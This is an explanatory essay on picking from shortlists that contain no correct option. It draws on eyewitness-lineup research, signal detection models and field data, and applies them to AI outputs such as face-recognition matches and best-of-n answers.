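# Choosing from AI-generated shortlists when no option is correct

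## Shortlists with no right answer: terms and basic arithmetic

A shortlist is a small set of options that a system or procedure produces for a person or another program to choose from. For example, face-recognition software returns faces that resemble a photograph, diagnostic tools return illnesses that might explain a patient's symptoms, and language models write several answers to one question or several fixes for one bug. Sometimes the right option isn't on the list. The only correct answer is then "none of these", but people often pick something anyway. Psychologists have long studied this problem in police lineups, where they call a lineup without the culprit "culprit-absent" or "target-absent".

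One such list led to a man being jailed in New York in April 2025. Two months earlier, a woman cleaning a Manhattan apartment building had seen a delivery man exposing himself. She described him as about 5 feet 6 and around 160 pounds. The New York Times (2025) reported that police ran a still from surveillance video through software that searches mug shots for the most similar faces. An examiner chose Trevis Williams from the results and wrote a report calling him only a "possible match". Investigators then showed the woman six photographs, all of Black men with dreadlocks and facial hair, and she picked Williams. Williams is 6 feet 2 and weighed 230 pounds, and his phone's location data put him about 12 miles away at the time. He spent more than two days in jail, and the case was dismissed that July.

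The case involved two shortlists, first the face-recognition results and then the six photographs shown to the woman. According to *Violations of NYPD's Facial Recognition Policies* (2025), a letter from the Legal Aid Society, which defended Williams, the department's face-recognition section searched first and found no match. A few hours later a different police unit supplied a possible match. Legal Aid does not know what the second unit did differently. The woman then picked Williams from the six photographs, none of which showed the culprit, and her choice became the main evidence. A police spokesman told the Times that there was probable cause for the arrest only once she had identified him. The city's police watchdog has since found weaknesses in the department's face-recognition policies, according to The Chief's *NYPD facial recognition practices face new scrutiny in watchdog report*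 (December 2026).

### The possible outcomes

A chooser can select an option from a shortlist or reject the whole list by answering "none of these". A rejection is correct if every option is wrong, and a miss if the list contains the right option. Choosing a wrong option is a false selection, whether or not the right one was also on the list.

| | Picks the right option | Picks a wrong option | Answers "none of these" |
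|---|---|---|---|
| Right option on the list | Right choice | False selection | Miss |
| All-wrong list | Impossible | False selection | Correct rejection |

The "impossible" cell is why all-wrong lists need separate treatment. Comparing the options more closely can correct a wrong choice on an ordinary list, but on an all-wrong list it can only lead the chooser to a different wrong option.

Lineup researchers divide the wrong choices further. A police lineup usually holds one suspect, who may or may not be guilty, and five fillers. A filler is an option known in advance to be wrong, included to help expose careless or guessed choices. Yang, Burke and Healy (2025), in *A multi-item signal detection theory model for eyewitness identification*, therefore count three responses (identify the suspect, identify a filler, reject the lineup) for guilty and for innocent suspects, which makes six outcomes.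 If the woman in Manhattan had picked any of the other five photographs, the detectives would have known at once that she was mistaken. Most AI shortlists have no such check. Nobody knows beforehand which of five suggested diagnoses is wrong, so a false selection looks the same as a right choice until something else exposes it.

In a forced choice, the chooser must pick an option and cannot reject the list, which removes the last column of the table. Every all-wrong list therefore ends in a false selection. A standard multiple-choice exam is a forced choice for anyone who answers every question. Best-of-n, a common way to get better output from a language model, is also a forced choice in its plain form. The system produces n candidate answers and keeps the one that a person or a scoring model ranks highest. If all n are bad, it returns the least bad one without marking it as bad.

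### Relative and absolute judgment

A chooser who uses relative judgment picks an option because it is better than the others on the list, while one who uses absolute judgment picks an option only if it meets a standard that does not depend on the others. The ACLU (2024), summarizing a settlement with the Detroit police, describes relative judgment in lineups: a witness who sees all the photos together may end up "selecting the one that looks most like the suspect" when none is a true match. The two kinds of judgment can lead to opposite choices. Suppose each option gets a score for how well it fits, and the best two score 1.7 and 1.6 on one list and 0.9 and −0.6 on another. A chooser who requires a score of at least 1.5 picks from the first list and rejects the second. A chooser who requires the leader to be at least 1 point ahead of the runner-up does the reverse, accepting a rather poor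 option because the others are worse. Real choosers may mix the two, and how witnesses actually judge is a question for research on police lineups.

### The strongest option and the criterion

The simplest mathematical treatment comes from signal detection theory, which psychologists use to describe yes-or-no decisions on uncertain evidence. Each option on the list has a match strength. For a witness, this is how strongly a face matches the memory of the culprit; for a program, it could be a similarity score. The chooser first finds the option with the highest match strength (a relative step), then accepts it if that strength reaches a minimum called the criterion (an absolute step). Otherwise, the chooser rejects the whole list. Yang and colleagues call this the MAX rule.

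Match strengths vary from list to list, and the model assumes that those of wrong options follow a normal (bell-shaped) distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The right option's strength comes from a distribution of the same shape with a higher mean. The distance between the two means, called discriminability and written d′, measures how well the chooser can tell right from wrong. In the main example of Yang and colleagues, d′ is 2. A six-option list that includes the right answer is one random draw from the higher distribution and five from the lower, while an all-wrong list is six draws from the lower. *Theoretical vs. empirical discriminability* describes lineups this way.

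Put the criterion at 1.5. A single wrong option, shown alone, reaches it with probability 0.067. That is a fairly careful chooser, who would wrongly accept about one option in fifteen. But the chooser rejects an all-wrong list only if every option on it falls short. If p is the chance that one wrong option passes and n is the number of options, the chance of that is (1 − p) multiplied by itself n times, so

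probability of a false selection from an all-wrong list = 1 − (1 − p)^n

With six options this is 1 − 0.933^6, or about 34%. The chooser is exactly as strict as before and now picks a wrong option from one all-wrong list in three. With twelve options the figure is 56%. (For the very large n that some AI systems use, the same formula has more drastic results, which belong with the methods for letting a model reject every candidate.)

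A single wrong option has an average strength of 0. Yang and colleagues calculate that the strongest of five wrong options averages 1.16. Its strength also varies less, with a variance of 0.45 compared with 1 for a single option. A longer list therefore reliably contains a more convincing wrong answer, even though no individual option has improved.

The obvious remedy is a stricter criterion. To bring false selections from six-option all-wrong lists back down to about 7%, the rate for a single option, each wrong option can have only about a 0.011 probability of passing, which requires a criterion of roughly 2.27. With d′ at 2, this also lowers the right option's chance of passing from 69% to 39%.

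Passing the criterion is not quite enough to be chosen, because a wrong option may happen to be stronger still. Working the model through for six options and a d′ of 2 gives these figures, with forced choice as the case in which there is no criterion:

| | Forced choice | Criterion 1.5 | Criterion 2.27 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right option on the list: right choice | 76% | 64% | 39% |
| Right option on the list: false selection | 24% | 14% | 4% |
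| Right option on the list: miss | 0% | 22% | 57% |
| All-wrong list: false selection | 100% | 34% | 7% |
| All-wrong list: correct rejection | 0% | 66% | 93% |

No column is best on every row, and moving the criterion won't change that. Only a larger d′ improves results on both kinds of list together, and that takes clearer evidence or a chooser who reads the evidence better. A high rate of correct rejections proves little by itself, because a chooser who rejects everything scores 100% on all-wrong lists.

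Criteria can also represent confidence. In the formal version of the rule in *Do sequential lineups impair underlying discriminability?*, the chooser has several criteria in ascending order. The chooser picks an option only if it reaches the lowest criterion, and reports a level of confidence set by the highest criterion it reaches. If the threshold is 1.5 for picking and 2.27 for saying "sure", then 34 of every 100 all-wrong lists yield a false selection, and the chooser is "sure" about roughly 7 of those 34. Yang and colleagues give reasons to think that people's confidence may not follow the same rule as their choices.

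In a fair lineup, an innocent suspect resembles the culprit no more than the fillers do. The 34% chance of a false selection is then spread evenly over six people, so the innocent suspect's share is about 5.7%. If the same witness saw that suspect alone, the risk would be 6.7%. Fillers therefore reduce the suspect's risk only slightly if the witness's criterion stays the same. In this example, they mainly expose unreliable witnesses, because five out of six false selections land on someone the police already know is innocent.

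The model can also be used in reverse to estimate the criterion and d′ from experimental results. For lists of n options, the nth root of the share of all-wrong lists that people rejected equals the share of the normal curve below the criterion. If people reject 66% of six-option all-wrong lists, the sixth root of 0.66 is 0.933, which puts the criterion at 1.5. Comparing rejections of all-wrong lists with misses on the other lists then gives d′. An experimenter who shows people only lists containing the right option cannot make this calculation, because there are no rejections of all-wrong lists to compare with the misses.

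These figures assume that the options are independent and that the wrong ones are random draws, and real lists will break both assumptions to some degree. Faces in a lineup share features, and so do five answers from the same language model, so their strengths tend to rise and fall together. That lowers the risk of a false selection. With a correlation of 0.5 between options, the 34% drops to about 23%, and if the options were perfect copies of each other it would be 6.7%, the same as for one option. Breaking the second assumption can raise the risk. A face search engine picks out the closest matches from a large database, so the wrong faces it returns are unusually good matches. If the wrong options on a list are on average just half a standard deviation stronger, the same criterion of 1.5 produces a false selection from about 65% of all-wrong lists. This second problem looks more serious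 for AI shortlists, because such systems are designed to find options that look right. The ACLU of Georgia, in *More than a dozen wrongful arrests*, makes this complaint about face recognition, describing it as a tool for finding similar faces, "most or all of whom aren't actually a match".

### Coverage

The table of outcomes separates shortlists that contain the right option from those that don't. In practice, people see both kinds and can't tell which one they have. How much to trust a pick therefore depends on coverage, the share of shortlists that contain the right option.

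Suppose a reviewer picks the right option on 70% of the lists that contain it, picks a wrong one on 10%, and rejects the other 20%. On all-wrong lists, the reviewer picks something 60% of the time. The reviewer then sees 100 lists from a system with 80% coverage. The 80 lists that contain the right option produce 56 right choices, 8 false selections and 16 misses. The 20 all-wrong lists produce 12 more false selections and 8 correct rejections. The reviewer therefore makes 76 picks, and 56 of them (about 74%) are right.

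With coverage at 50%, the same reviewer makes 35 right choices, 5 false selections from lists that held the right option, and 30 from lists that did not. Half of the 70 picks are wrong, although the reviewer is as careful as before. A manager who tracked only how often the reviewer picks something would see a drop from 76 to 70 per hundred lists, which is easy to overlook. At 20% coverage, only about 22% of picks would be right.

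As coverage falls, the reviewer's picks are less likely to be correct and rejections are more likely to be. At 80% coverage, the reviewer rejects 24 lists and is right about 8 of them, or a third. At 50% coverage, the reviewer rejects 30 and is right about 20, or two-thirds. So overruling every "none of these" because the system usually includes the answer may be sensible with a good system, but a mistake with a mediocre one, or even a good one on unusually hard cases.

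Where to set the criterion also depends partly on coverage. In the six-option model at 50% coverage, a criterion of 1.5 produces about 32 right choices and 24 false selections per hundred lists, so 57% of picks are right. Raising the criterion to 2.27 produces about 19 right choices and 5 false selections, so 78% of picks are right. The stricter criterion avoids about 19 false selections but loses about 13 right choices. That is presumably a good trade when the choice leads to an arrest, but it could easily be a bad one for a list of possible diagnoses, where a miss may leave a treatable illness untreated.

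## Police lineups without the culprit

American police usually run lineups with photographs, choosing fillers who resemble the suspect or fit the witness's description. Researchers recommend that the officer running the lineup not know which photograph is the suspect's, and that they warn the witness that the culprit may be absent. The culprit is absent whenever the police suspect the wrong person, and nobody in the room can know this at the time.

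Experimenters know whether the culprit is in a lineup because they stage or film the crime themselves. In *Suspect identification accuracy from lineups, in the lab and in the field*, Wixted and Mickes (2025) report the results of a large online experiment by the psychologists Ayala, Smith and Wells. When six faces appeared together and the culprit was among them, 64% of 1,390 witnesses chose the culprit, 15% chose a filler and 20% rejected the lineup. When the culprit was absent, 60% of 1,383 witnesses correctly rejected the lineup and 40% chose someone.

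Witnesses make false selections more often when culprit-absent lineups are longer. *Eyewitness Lineup Identity (ELI) database* estimates the risk to an innocent suspect at 4.9% in culprit-absent lineups of six, 4.3% in lineups of nine and 3.4% in lineups of twelve. These estimates are all false selections divided by the number of faces, so witnesses must have picked someone from about 29%, 39% and 41% of these lineups. If each face's chance of being picked were independent of the others, going from six to twelve faces would have raised the figure from 29% to about 50%, rather than 41%. Lineup faces resemble one another, which probably explains part of the gap.

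### How many real lineups lack the culprit

*Estimating the reliability of eyewitness identifications from police lineups* (Wixted, Mickes and colleagues, 2016) analyzed 348 photo lineups from a 2013 field study in the robbery division of the Houston Police Department. The investigator running each lineup did not know who the suspect was. Witnesses picked the suspect 114 times, picked a filler 104 times and rejected the lineup 130 times, so nearly half of the picks were known mistakes. *On the possible advantages of combining small lineups with instructions* cites a similar result from a field study of 1,039 real lineups, in which about 40% of identifications were of fillers.

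Nobody knows which of the 348 suspects were guilty, but the picks can be used to estimate how many witnesses recognized a guilty suspect. In a fair lineup, witnesses pick an innocent suspect no more often than they pick any single filler. The five fillers drew 104 picks, or about 21 each, so guessing would account for about 21 of the 114 suspect picks. The other 93 or so presumably came from witnesses who recognized a guilty suspect. But 93 recognitions could mean many guilty suspects whom witnesses remembered poorly, or fewer whom they remembered well. Witnesses recognized about 54% of the guilty suspects if half of all suspects were guilty, and about 77% if 35% were.

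Witnesses' confidence helps to decide between these possibilities. They made 71 suspect picks with high confidence and 15 with low, compared with 17 and 54 filler picks. So many confident suspect picks suggest strong memories, and therefore fewer guilty suspects. Wixted and colleagues estimated the share of guilty suspects by fitting the signal detection model with three criteria, for low, medium and high confidence. In the best fit, 35% of the lineups contained the culprit and the other 65% contained an innocent suspect. Fixing the share at 50% made the fit significantly worse.

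The culprit was in 35% of the lineups, which is the equivalent of coverage for an AI shortlist. The fitted values imply that witnesses picked someone from about 48% of the lineups without the culprit, and that roughly 18 of the 114 identified suspects were innocent. They also imply that more than nine in ten rejections were correct, so a detective who treated "none of these" as a failure of the witness's memory would usually have been wrong.

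All this depends on the lineups being fair. If innocent suspects stood out, some of the 93 extra picks counted as recognitions would be mistakes. To check, the Houston researchers showed a sample of 30 lineups to 49 people who had not seen the crimes and gave them only a description of the suspect. They picked the suspect 18% of the time, close to the 17% expected by chance. Critics replied that a lineup can pass this test and still be biased, for instance if the witness has already seen the suspect's photograph on social media.

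The method has been reasonably accurate on data where the true answer is known. Cohen, Starns and colleagues tested it on experimental data in *Estimating the proportion of guilty suspects and posterior probability of guilt* (2020). According to the Psychonomic Society's *Psychological science can now tell us how many innocent suspects are in police lineups*, they pooled 13 experiments with 10,137 decisions and recovered the true share of guilty suspects when lineups were fair, but not when they were unfair. Wixted and Mickes applied the method to the Ayala data as if they did not know which lineups held the culprit. It estimated 45% where the true share was 50%, and 60% where it was 61%. They also refitted the Houston data with a model that let innocent suspects match memory better than fillers do, and again got 35%.

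That supports the estimate reasonably well, but the estimate covers only one robbery division in one year. Wixted and Mickes know of no comparable figure for any other jurisdiction.

### Taking the culprit out

Most experiments make a culprit-absent lineup by replacing the culprit with a lookalike. This makes the result slightly harder to interpret, because some witnesses may pick the new face. In 1993 the psychologist Gary Wells published a test in *American Psychologist* that avoided this problem. He had 200 people witness a staged crime. Half then saw a six-person lineup that included the culprit, and the other half saw the same lineup with the culprit's photograph removed and not replaced.

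With the culprit present, 54% of witnesses chose the culprit, 25% chose a filler and 21% rejected the lineup. Another group saw the lineup with the culprit removed. Only 32% of them rejected it, and the other 68% wrongly picked one of the five remaining faces. If the 54% had all chosen the culprit because they recognized the face, rejections should have risen to about 75%. The share choosing the most popular filler rose from 13% to 38%.

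Of every 54 witnesses who would have chosen the culprit, only about 11 seem to have switched to "none of these" when the culprit was absent. The other 43 picked the next-best face. Researchers call this the target-to-foil shift ("foil" is another word for filler).

Wells took the shift as evidence for relative judgment, an idea he had proposed in the 1980s. *Relative judgment theory and the mediation of facial recognition* (McAdoo and Gronlund, 2016) quotes him as saying that the witness appears to pick whoever "most resembles the witnesses' memory" compared with the rest of the lineup. Wells, Steblay and Dysart later said that a witness who can't answer the hard question ("Is this the culprit?") answers an easier one instead ("Which is the closest?"). Both questions usually have the same answer when the culprit is present, but the easier one has an answer even when the culprit is absent,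 because some face is always the closest. Lindsay and Wells concluded that relative judgment does little harm when the culprit is present and a lot when the culprit is absent, and they proposed showing the faces one at a time to discourage it.

The theory was never a formal model, and its supporters' descriptions of it don't quite agree. In some accounts, the witness compares real but weak memories of several faces. In others, a witness who recognizes nobody guesses, so a correct pick is luck. McAdoo and Gronlund tested the guessing version with a ranking task. People study some items well and others poorly, then rank small sets of options from most to least likely to be one they studied. If people are only guessing when they fail to rank the studied item first, a well-studied item should be no more likely to come second than a poorly studied one. In an earlier experiment with words, by Kellen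 and Klauer, when the studied word did not come first, it came second 63% of the time if it was well studied and 55% if it was poorly studied. McAdoo and Gronlund found the same kind of pattern with faces. People who miss the right face still have some memory of it, which is evidence against pure guessing but not against the other version of the theory.

### The same shift from an absolute rule

Steven Clark, a psychologist at the University of California, Riverside, developed WITNESS, a computer model of witnesses. *The impact of fillers on lineup performance* (Wetmore, McAdoo and colleagues, 2017) explains how it works. The program represents a culprit as 100 random numbers, which stand for features such as nose size. It builds the witness's memory by copying each feature correctly with some probability (Wetmore and colleagues mostly used 30%) and filling in the rest with noise. Fillers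 share a set proportion of the culprit's features. The program multiplies each face by the memory, feature by feature, and adds up the results to get a match value. A filler that shares 60% of the culprit's features gets, on average, 60% of the culprit's match value. The program then applies a decision rule and repeats the process for thousands of simulated witnesses.

Yang and colleagues describe the two ingredients of that rule. BEST, the absolute part, looks only at the match value of the best face. DIFF, the relative part, looks at how far the best face is ahead of the runner-up. The model adds them with adjustable weights and picks the best face if

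(weight of BEST × best match) + (weight of DIFF × (best match − next-best match)) > criterion

Clark and colleagues set the weight of DIFF to zero, so the simulated witness compared the strengths of the faces only to find the strongest. The target-to-foil shift still appeared, so it can't by itself prove relative judgment.

The simpler model from the previous section shows why. In that model, witnesses with a discriminability (d′) of 2 and a lenient criterion of 0.8 choose the culprit about 75% of the time from a lineup of the culprit and five fillers. If the culprit is removed, nearly two-thirds of the witnesses who would have chosen the culprit pick a filler instead. They apply the same criterion in both lineups. At least one filler already passed it when the culprit was present, but the culprit was a stronger match.

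For this inference, Wells assumed that a witness who recognizes the culprit would find every other face unacceptable, but a witness with a lenient absolute standard may accept several faces.

This reply is incomplete because the plain version of the model can't reproduce Wells's percentages. If match strengths are independent and the criterion stays fixed, the share of witnesses who reject all six faces should equal the share who reject the five fillers multiplied by the chance that the culprit falls short of the criterion. Wells's figures for those shares are 21% and 32%, which makes that chance about 66%. The culprit would then meet the criterion for only about 34% of witnesses, but 54% chose the culprit.

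One possibility is that match strengths rise and fall together, as they do in WITNESS, where fillers share the culprit's features and the program compares all of them with the same memory. Another is that some witnesses are far more lenient than others. A third is that witnesses lower their criterion when no face stands out, which would restore much of Wells's explanation. A witness who would accept almost anyone also behaves just like one who simply picks the closest face, so the removal experiment would give the same result for both.

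If comparison between faces causes the shift, as the relative theory holds, showing the faces one at a time should shrink it. Clark and Davey tested this in two experiments published in 2005 and found the shift equally large whether the faces appeared together or one at a time.

Cases where BEST and DIFF disagree are more informative. Under a pure BEST rule, adding a face to a lineup can only make the witness more likely to pick someone. Under a pure DIFF rule, adding a second strong face can make a pick less likely, because it shrinks the strongest face's lead. Confidence should depend on the strongest face's own strength under BEST and on its lead under DIFF. Andrew Smith and colleagues compared the two kinds of model in *Cognition* in 2024 and found that absolute models, like BEST, predicted what witnesses did better than relative models, like DIFF. Smith has also published with Wells,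 so the result does not come only from longtime opponents of the relative theory.

The 2025 model of Yang and colleagues clarifies the disagreement but doesn't resolve it. Earlier models plotted the strengths of all faces on a single line. Yang and colleagues treat a lineup as one point in a space with a dimension for each face, and a decision rule divides that space into regions for picking the suspect, picking a filler and rejecting the lineup. With two faces, an absolute rule rejects the lineup if the point falls in the lower-left corner, where both faces are weak. A relative rule rejects it if the point falls in a diagonal band where the faces are about equally strong, however strong they are. The basic version of the model assumes an absolute rule, so it isn't evidence for one.

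The Ensemble model of Wixted and others, which Yang and colleagues review, is a more respectable modern form of relative judgment. In this model, the witness compares each face with the average of the lineup. Everyone in a fair lineup shares the features in the witness's description, so those features can't show who is guilty, and subtracting the average removes them. That should help a witness find the culprit among similar faces. It looks less useful when the culprit is absent, because subtracting the average also removes the evidence that the whole lineup is a poor match.

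Overall, the evidence now favors the absolute account of how witnesses decide. This matters less in practice than one might expect, because witnesses whose absolute criterion is too lenient will also pick an innocent person from most culprit-absent lineups.

### Noticing that nobody fits

A witness may correctly reject a lineup because they notice that none of the faces can be the culprit, or because they see nobody familiar and decline to guess. Unlike the models above, the two-high-threshold model separates these two cases. Menne, Winter and colleagues (2022) tested it on eight published data sets in *A validation of the two-high threshold eyewitness identification model*.

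The model has four probabilities. When the culprit is present, the witness detects the culprit with probability dP and picks them. When the culprit is absent, the witness detects the absence with probability dA and rejects the lineup. Menne and colleagues give the example of a witness who remembers that the culprit had no birthmark and sees a lineup in which everybody has one. If detection fails, the witness may pick the suspect because the suspect stands out (probability b). Marvin Anderson's photograph was in color in a lineup where the fillers' were in black and white. A witness picked him, and he spent 15 years in prison for a rape he did not commit. If neither happens, the witness guesses at random among the faces with probability g and otherwise rejects the lineup.

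In a fair six-person lineup b is zero, which leaves

filler picks, culprit present = (1 − dP) × g × 5/6

rejections, culprit present = (1 − dP) × (1 − g)

all picks, culprit absent = (1 − dA) × g

Solving these equations for the Ayala counts gives a dP of 0.61, a g of 0.47 and a dA of only 0.14. Witnesses were about four times as likely to detect the culprit when he was present as to detect his absence when he was missing. Of the 60 correct rejections per 100 culprit-absent lineups, about 14 came from witnesses who noticed the absence, and about 45 from witnesses who didn't notice it but happened not to guess. For lineups in the same experiment that showed one face at a time, dP is 0.52 and dA is 0.10.

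Menne and colleagues similarly conclude that witnesses often fail to detect the culprit's absence spontaneously, but can in some circumstances. Techniques designed to help children and older adults reject culprit-absent lineups raised dA, the model's estimate of the probability of detecting that absence, while a hint that the culprit was in the lineup mainly affected guessing. If the model is right, a warning against guessing and a method that helps people notice a mismatch reduce false selections in different ways, so a fall in false selections alone doesn't show which one has worked.

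The signal detection model has no process for detecting absence, but it fits the same data fairly well. With the criterion that Wixted and Mickes estimated from these lineups (1.41), it predicts that witnesses reject 61% of the culprit-absent ones, and they rejected 60%. In this model, witnesses reject a lineup simply because no face is familiar enough. The low value of dA may therefore reflect how little there is to detect rather than a weak ability, since the only sign of a missing culprit is six mediocre matches.

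### Confidence at the first identification

Psychologists used to advise courts that a witness's confidence is a weak indicator of accuracy. Most now think it is a good one if the police record it at the first lineup and run that lineup properly. In a recent survey reported in the BBC Science Focus article *Decades of research say eyewitness testimony can't be trusted*, 90% of experts agreed that confidence can be informative under those conditions.

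The Ayala experiment shows how useful a witness's confidence is and how much of its apparent value depends on fillers. Witnesses rated their confidence from 0 to 100, and Wixted and Mickes count 90 or more as high, 70 to 80 as medium and 60 or less as low. The counts below are for lineups that showed all six faces together, about half of which included the culprit.

| Confidence | Identified suspects who were guilty | All picks that were right | Culprit-absent lineups with such a pick |
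|---|---|---|---|
| High | 98% | 86% | 4% |
| Medium | 92% | 57% | 9% |
| Low | 80% | 33% | 28% |

Courts care about the first column, because the police don't prosecute fillers. The second column applies to an ordinary AI shortlist, which has no fillers. By that measure, a confident pick is right 86% of the time instead of 98%, and a hesitant one is usually wrong. The last column is more encouraging, because only 4% of the witnesses who saw a culprit-absent lineup picked somebody with high confidence, although 40% picked somebody.

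The estimates for Houston are similar for high-confidence picks. If half the suspects were guilty, 97% of the suspects whom witnesses picked with high confidence were guilty, compared with 64% of those picked with low confidence.

Researchers disagree about how well confidence predicts accuracy when the witness had a poor view. In the Ayala experiment, high-confidence identifications were still 89% accurate when witnesses saw the culprit from a simulated 210 feet, but there were only 33 of them, compared with more than 400 at 10 feet. In a harder experiment by Lockamyeir and colleagues, accuracy fell to about 63% at 20 meters, based on 19 identifications. Wixted and Mickes argue that most witnesses who had a bad view know it and don't claim to be sure. *Using live-action 360-degree video to assess the impact of exposure duration*, which tested children and adults in a more realistic setting,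 found that high confidence did not predict accuracy. The safest conclusion is that confidence predicts accuracy well for witnesses who had a reasonable view, and that there is not enough data on the others.

Wrongful convictions are consistent with all this, even though the witnesses at those trials were often certain, because that certainty may come months or years after the first lineup. Brandon Garrett, a law professor, examined 161 DNA exonerations involving mistaken witnesses for a book published in 2011. Records for 92 of them described the first identification, and according to BBC Science Focus, none of those witnesses had been confident at that point. An article by the Association for Psychological Science says that in 64 cases the witnesses had at first picked somebody else or nobody.

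A larger analysis that Wixted published in 2025 covered more than 900 exonerations in which a witness had misidentified the defendant in court. His team found reports of the first identification attempt for 208. Only 18 of these witnesses had confidently identified the innocent suspect at that point. The other 190, about nine in ten, had rejected everyone in the lineup, picked a filler or identified the suspect hesitantly. Some had correctly answered "none of these" but later changed their minds, either on their own or because others persuaded them.

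Mickes, Wilson and Wixted (2025), in *The cognitive science of eyewitness memory*, conclude that this early evidence often points toward a convicted defendant's innocence and that courts often ignore it. A lineup changes the memory it tests, because the suspect's face will look familiar the next time the witness sees it. *The science of human memory versus the federal rules of evidence* (2026) argues that American rules of evidence wrongly favor testimony given under oath at trial over earlier evidence, although trial is the last and most contaminated test of the witness's memory. Wixted has counted five exonerations in which a weak or negative first identification helped to overturn the conviction. Elizabeth Loftus, whose experiments established how easily memories change, thinks he overstates how accurate memory is.

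Every defendant in the exoneration figures was innocent, so the figures don't measure how often witnesses reject a lineup that contains the guilty person. The Ayala experiment tested both kinds of lineup. Witnesses rejected 60% of lineups without the culprit and 20% of lineups that included the culprit, so a rejection is about three times as likely when the suspect is innocent. If 35% of suspects are guilty to begin with, as in the Houston estimate, a rejection lowers the chance of guilt to about 16%. Detectives should then look hard for another suspect, although the rejection doesn't clear this one.

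If the lineup was fair, a hesitant identification of the suspect points slightly toward guilt, although Wixted and Mickes group hesitant identifications with rejections as signs of innocence. In Ayala's data, a low-confidence pick of the suspect was about four times as likely when the suspect was guilty as when the suspect was innocent. The Houston estimates imply a ratio of a little under two. Either way, a hesitant pick supports guilt much less than a jury would infer from the same witness's certainty at trial.

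## Lineup procedures meant to make rejection easier

Since the early 1980s, psychologists have tried to design lineups that witnesses will reject when the culprit is absent. A new design may help witnesses discriminate better (a higher d′) or just raise their criterion for choosing someone. To find out which, researchers look at misses as well as correct rejections. If both rise, a stricter criterion may fully explain the change, but if only correct rejections rise, witnesses are discriminating better.

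### Warning that the culprit may be absent

The simplest reform is to tell witnesses that the culprit may or may not be in the lineup. Malpass and Devine tested this in 1981 by staging an act of vandalism in front of students, 100 of whom later viewed a live lineup of five men. Some read instructions implying that the vandal was there, and they had to ask how to reject the lineup because their form had no option for it. The others read that he might be absent, and they could circle a zero to reject the lineup. In counts reconstructed by Menne and colleagues, correct rejections rose from 23% to 67% with the warning, and correct identifications from 75% to 83%.

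This apparent improvement without a tradeoff is uncertain because each percentage is based on fewer than 30 people, and the experiment changed the form as well as the instructions. Lampinen and colleagues later ran a much larger test with 995 students, who watched a 15-second video of a woman stealing a backpack and then saw six faces. The warning raised correct rejections from 9% to 30% and lowered correct identifications from 41% to 36%. A third group also heard that clearing an innocent person matters as much as finding the culprit, and that the police would keep investigating either way. This group did no better than the group that heard only the warning.

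The six-option signal detection model can reproduce most of this by changing only the criterion, which the two rejection rates put at 0.44 without the warning and 0.91 with it. If d′ is about 0.9 in both groups, correct identifications should fall from about 41% to 36%, as they did. The model fits misses less well, predicting 4% and 19% when the actual rates were 6% and 13%. So the warning seems to make witnesses more careful without helping them discriminate. It is still worth giving because it is free and corrects a false assumption, but 70% of the warned students who saw a culprit-absent lineup picked someone.

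### Saying that the culprit is probably absent

A stronger instruction tells witnesses that the culprit is unlikely to be in the lineup. Winter, Menne and colleagues (2022), in *Experimental validation of a multinomial processing tree model*, showed 754 people a video of four football hooligans attacking a rival fan, followed by four lineups, two of which included one of the attackers. Before each lineup, half the participants were told that it was likely to include a culprit and that "You simply have to choose him". The other half were told that this was unlikely and that they should choose only if very certain. In the two-high-threshold model, which separates recognizing the culprit from guessing, the second instruction greatly reduced guessing and did not significantly affect recognition.

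Amelie Therre and colleagues combined this instruction with shorter lineups in *On the possible advantages of combining small lineups with instructions*. They used the same video and compared the "unlikely" wording with a neutral warning, in lineups of three or six faces. These are the results for the 1,027 people who saw all the faces in a lineup at once.

| Lineup and instruction | Culprit present: right choice | Culprit present: miss | Culprit absent: correct rejection | Culprit absent: innocent suspect picked |
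|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six faces, neutral | 36% | 38% | 53% | 12% |
| Six faces, "unlikely" | 29% | 52% | 70% | 8% |
| Three faces, neutral | 49% | 33% | 55% | 18% |
| Three faces, "unlikely" | 43% | 45% | 67% | 15% |

At either length, the "unlikely" wording led to more correct rejections but also more misses, as a stricter criterion would. Because none of the differences they tested was significant, Therre and colleagues conclude that the wording did not change recognition of the culprit.

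However, the estimated chance of recognizing the culprit was lower with the "unlikely" wording in all four of their comparisons and in both of Winter and colleagues'. If the wording had no effect, all six differences would fall in the same direction only about once in 32 times. The wording probably prevents some real recognitions as well as guesses.

The wording was also untrue, since half the lineups contained a culprit. It would have been more accurate in Houston, where an estimated 35% of lineups did.

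Under the neutral warning, halving the lineup raised correct rejections only from 53% to 55%. If witnesses had kept the same criterion and the faces' match strengths were independent, having half as many faces to mistake for the culprit should have raised the rate to about 73%. Witnesses may relax their standards when they have fewer faces to choose from.

Combining the two changes did better. Compared with the standard lineup of six and a neutral warning, three faces with the "unlikely" wording gave more right choices (43% against 36%) and more correct rejections (67% against 53%). A separate experiment with 1,006 people, who saw the faces one at a time, found the same pattern. Part of the reason is that there are fewer wrong faces to pick. The drawback for the police is that, with fewer fillers, more of the remaining guesses fall on the innocent suspect. The innocent suspect was chosen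 15% of the time against 12%, which Therre and colleagues treat as equal because the difference was not significant. This drawback disappears on a shortlist without fillers, because every false selection is equally harmful. But shortening a real list can remove the right option, whereas these experimenters never removed the culprit when they shortened a lineup.

### Showing one face at a time

Lindsay and Wells published the first test of their sequential lineup in 1985. The witness says whether each photograph shows the culprit before seeing the next. In the original version, the witness can't go back, doesn't know how many photographs are coming, and sees no more after saying yes. In their experiment, identifications of the innocent suspect fell from 43% to 17%, while correct identifications fell from 58% to 50%, a difference that was not significant. Police in Canada, the United Kingdom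 and about 30% of American jurisdictions have adopted some form of the procedure.

In *Do sequential lineups impair underlying discriminability?*, Matthew Kaesler and colleagues ran a larger comparison with 589 people. Correct rejections rose from 43% when the faces appeared together to 57% when they appeared one at a time, but correct identifications fell from 71% to 58%. Estimated discriminability (d′) was almost the same, at 1.83 and 1.89. The criterion for picking anyone rose from 1.16 to 1.41, while the criteria for higher levels of confidence barely changed. Sequential presentation therefore seems to have removed mostly hesitant picks, some of which were right.

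The same team also reanalyzed 22 older studies and found that participants used a stricter criterion in sequential lineups, with no clear difference in d′. In eight more recent studies, they found no significant difference in criterion or d′. Across all 10,913 participants, d′ was on average 0.09 higher when the faces were shown together, a very small difference.

Some researchers have reported that sequential lineups make witnesses worse at telling guilty suspects from innocent ones. Kaesler and colleagues attribute much of this to the rule that the lineup stops at the first yes. A lenient witness may pick a filler before seeing the culprit, so being more lenient can reduce correct identifications. This lowers the procedure's measured performance even if the witness's memory is just as good.

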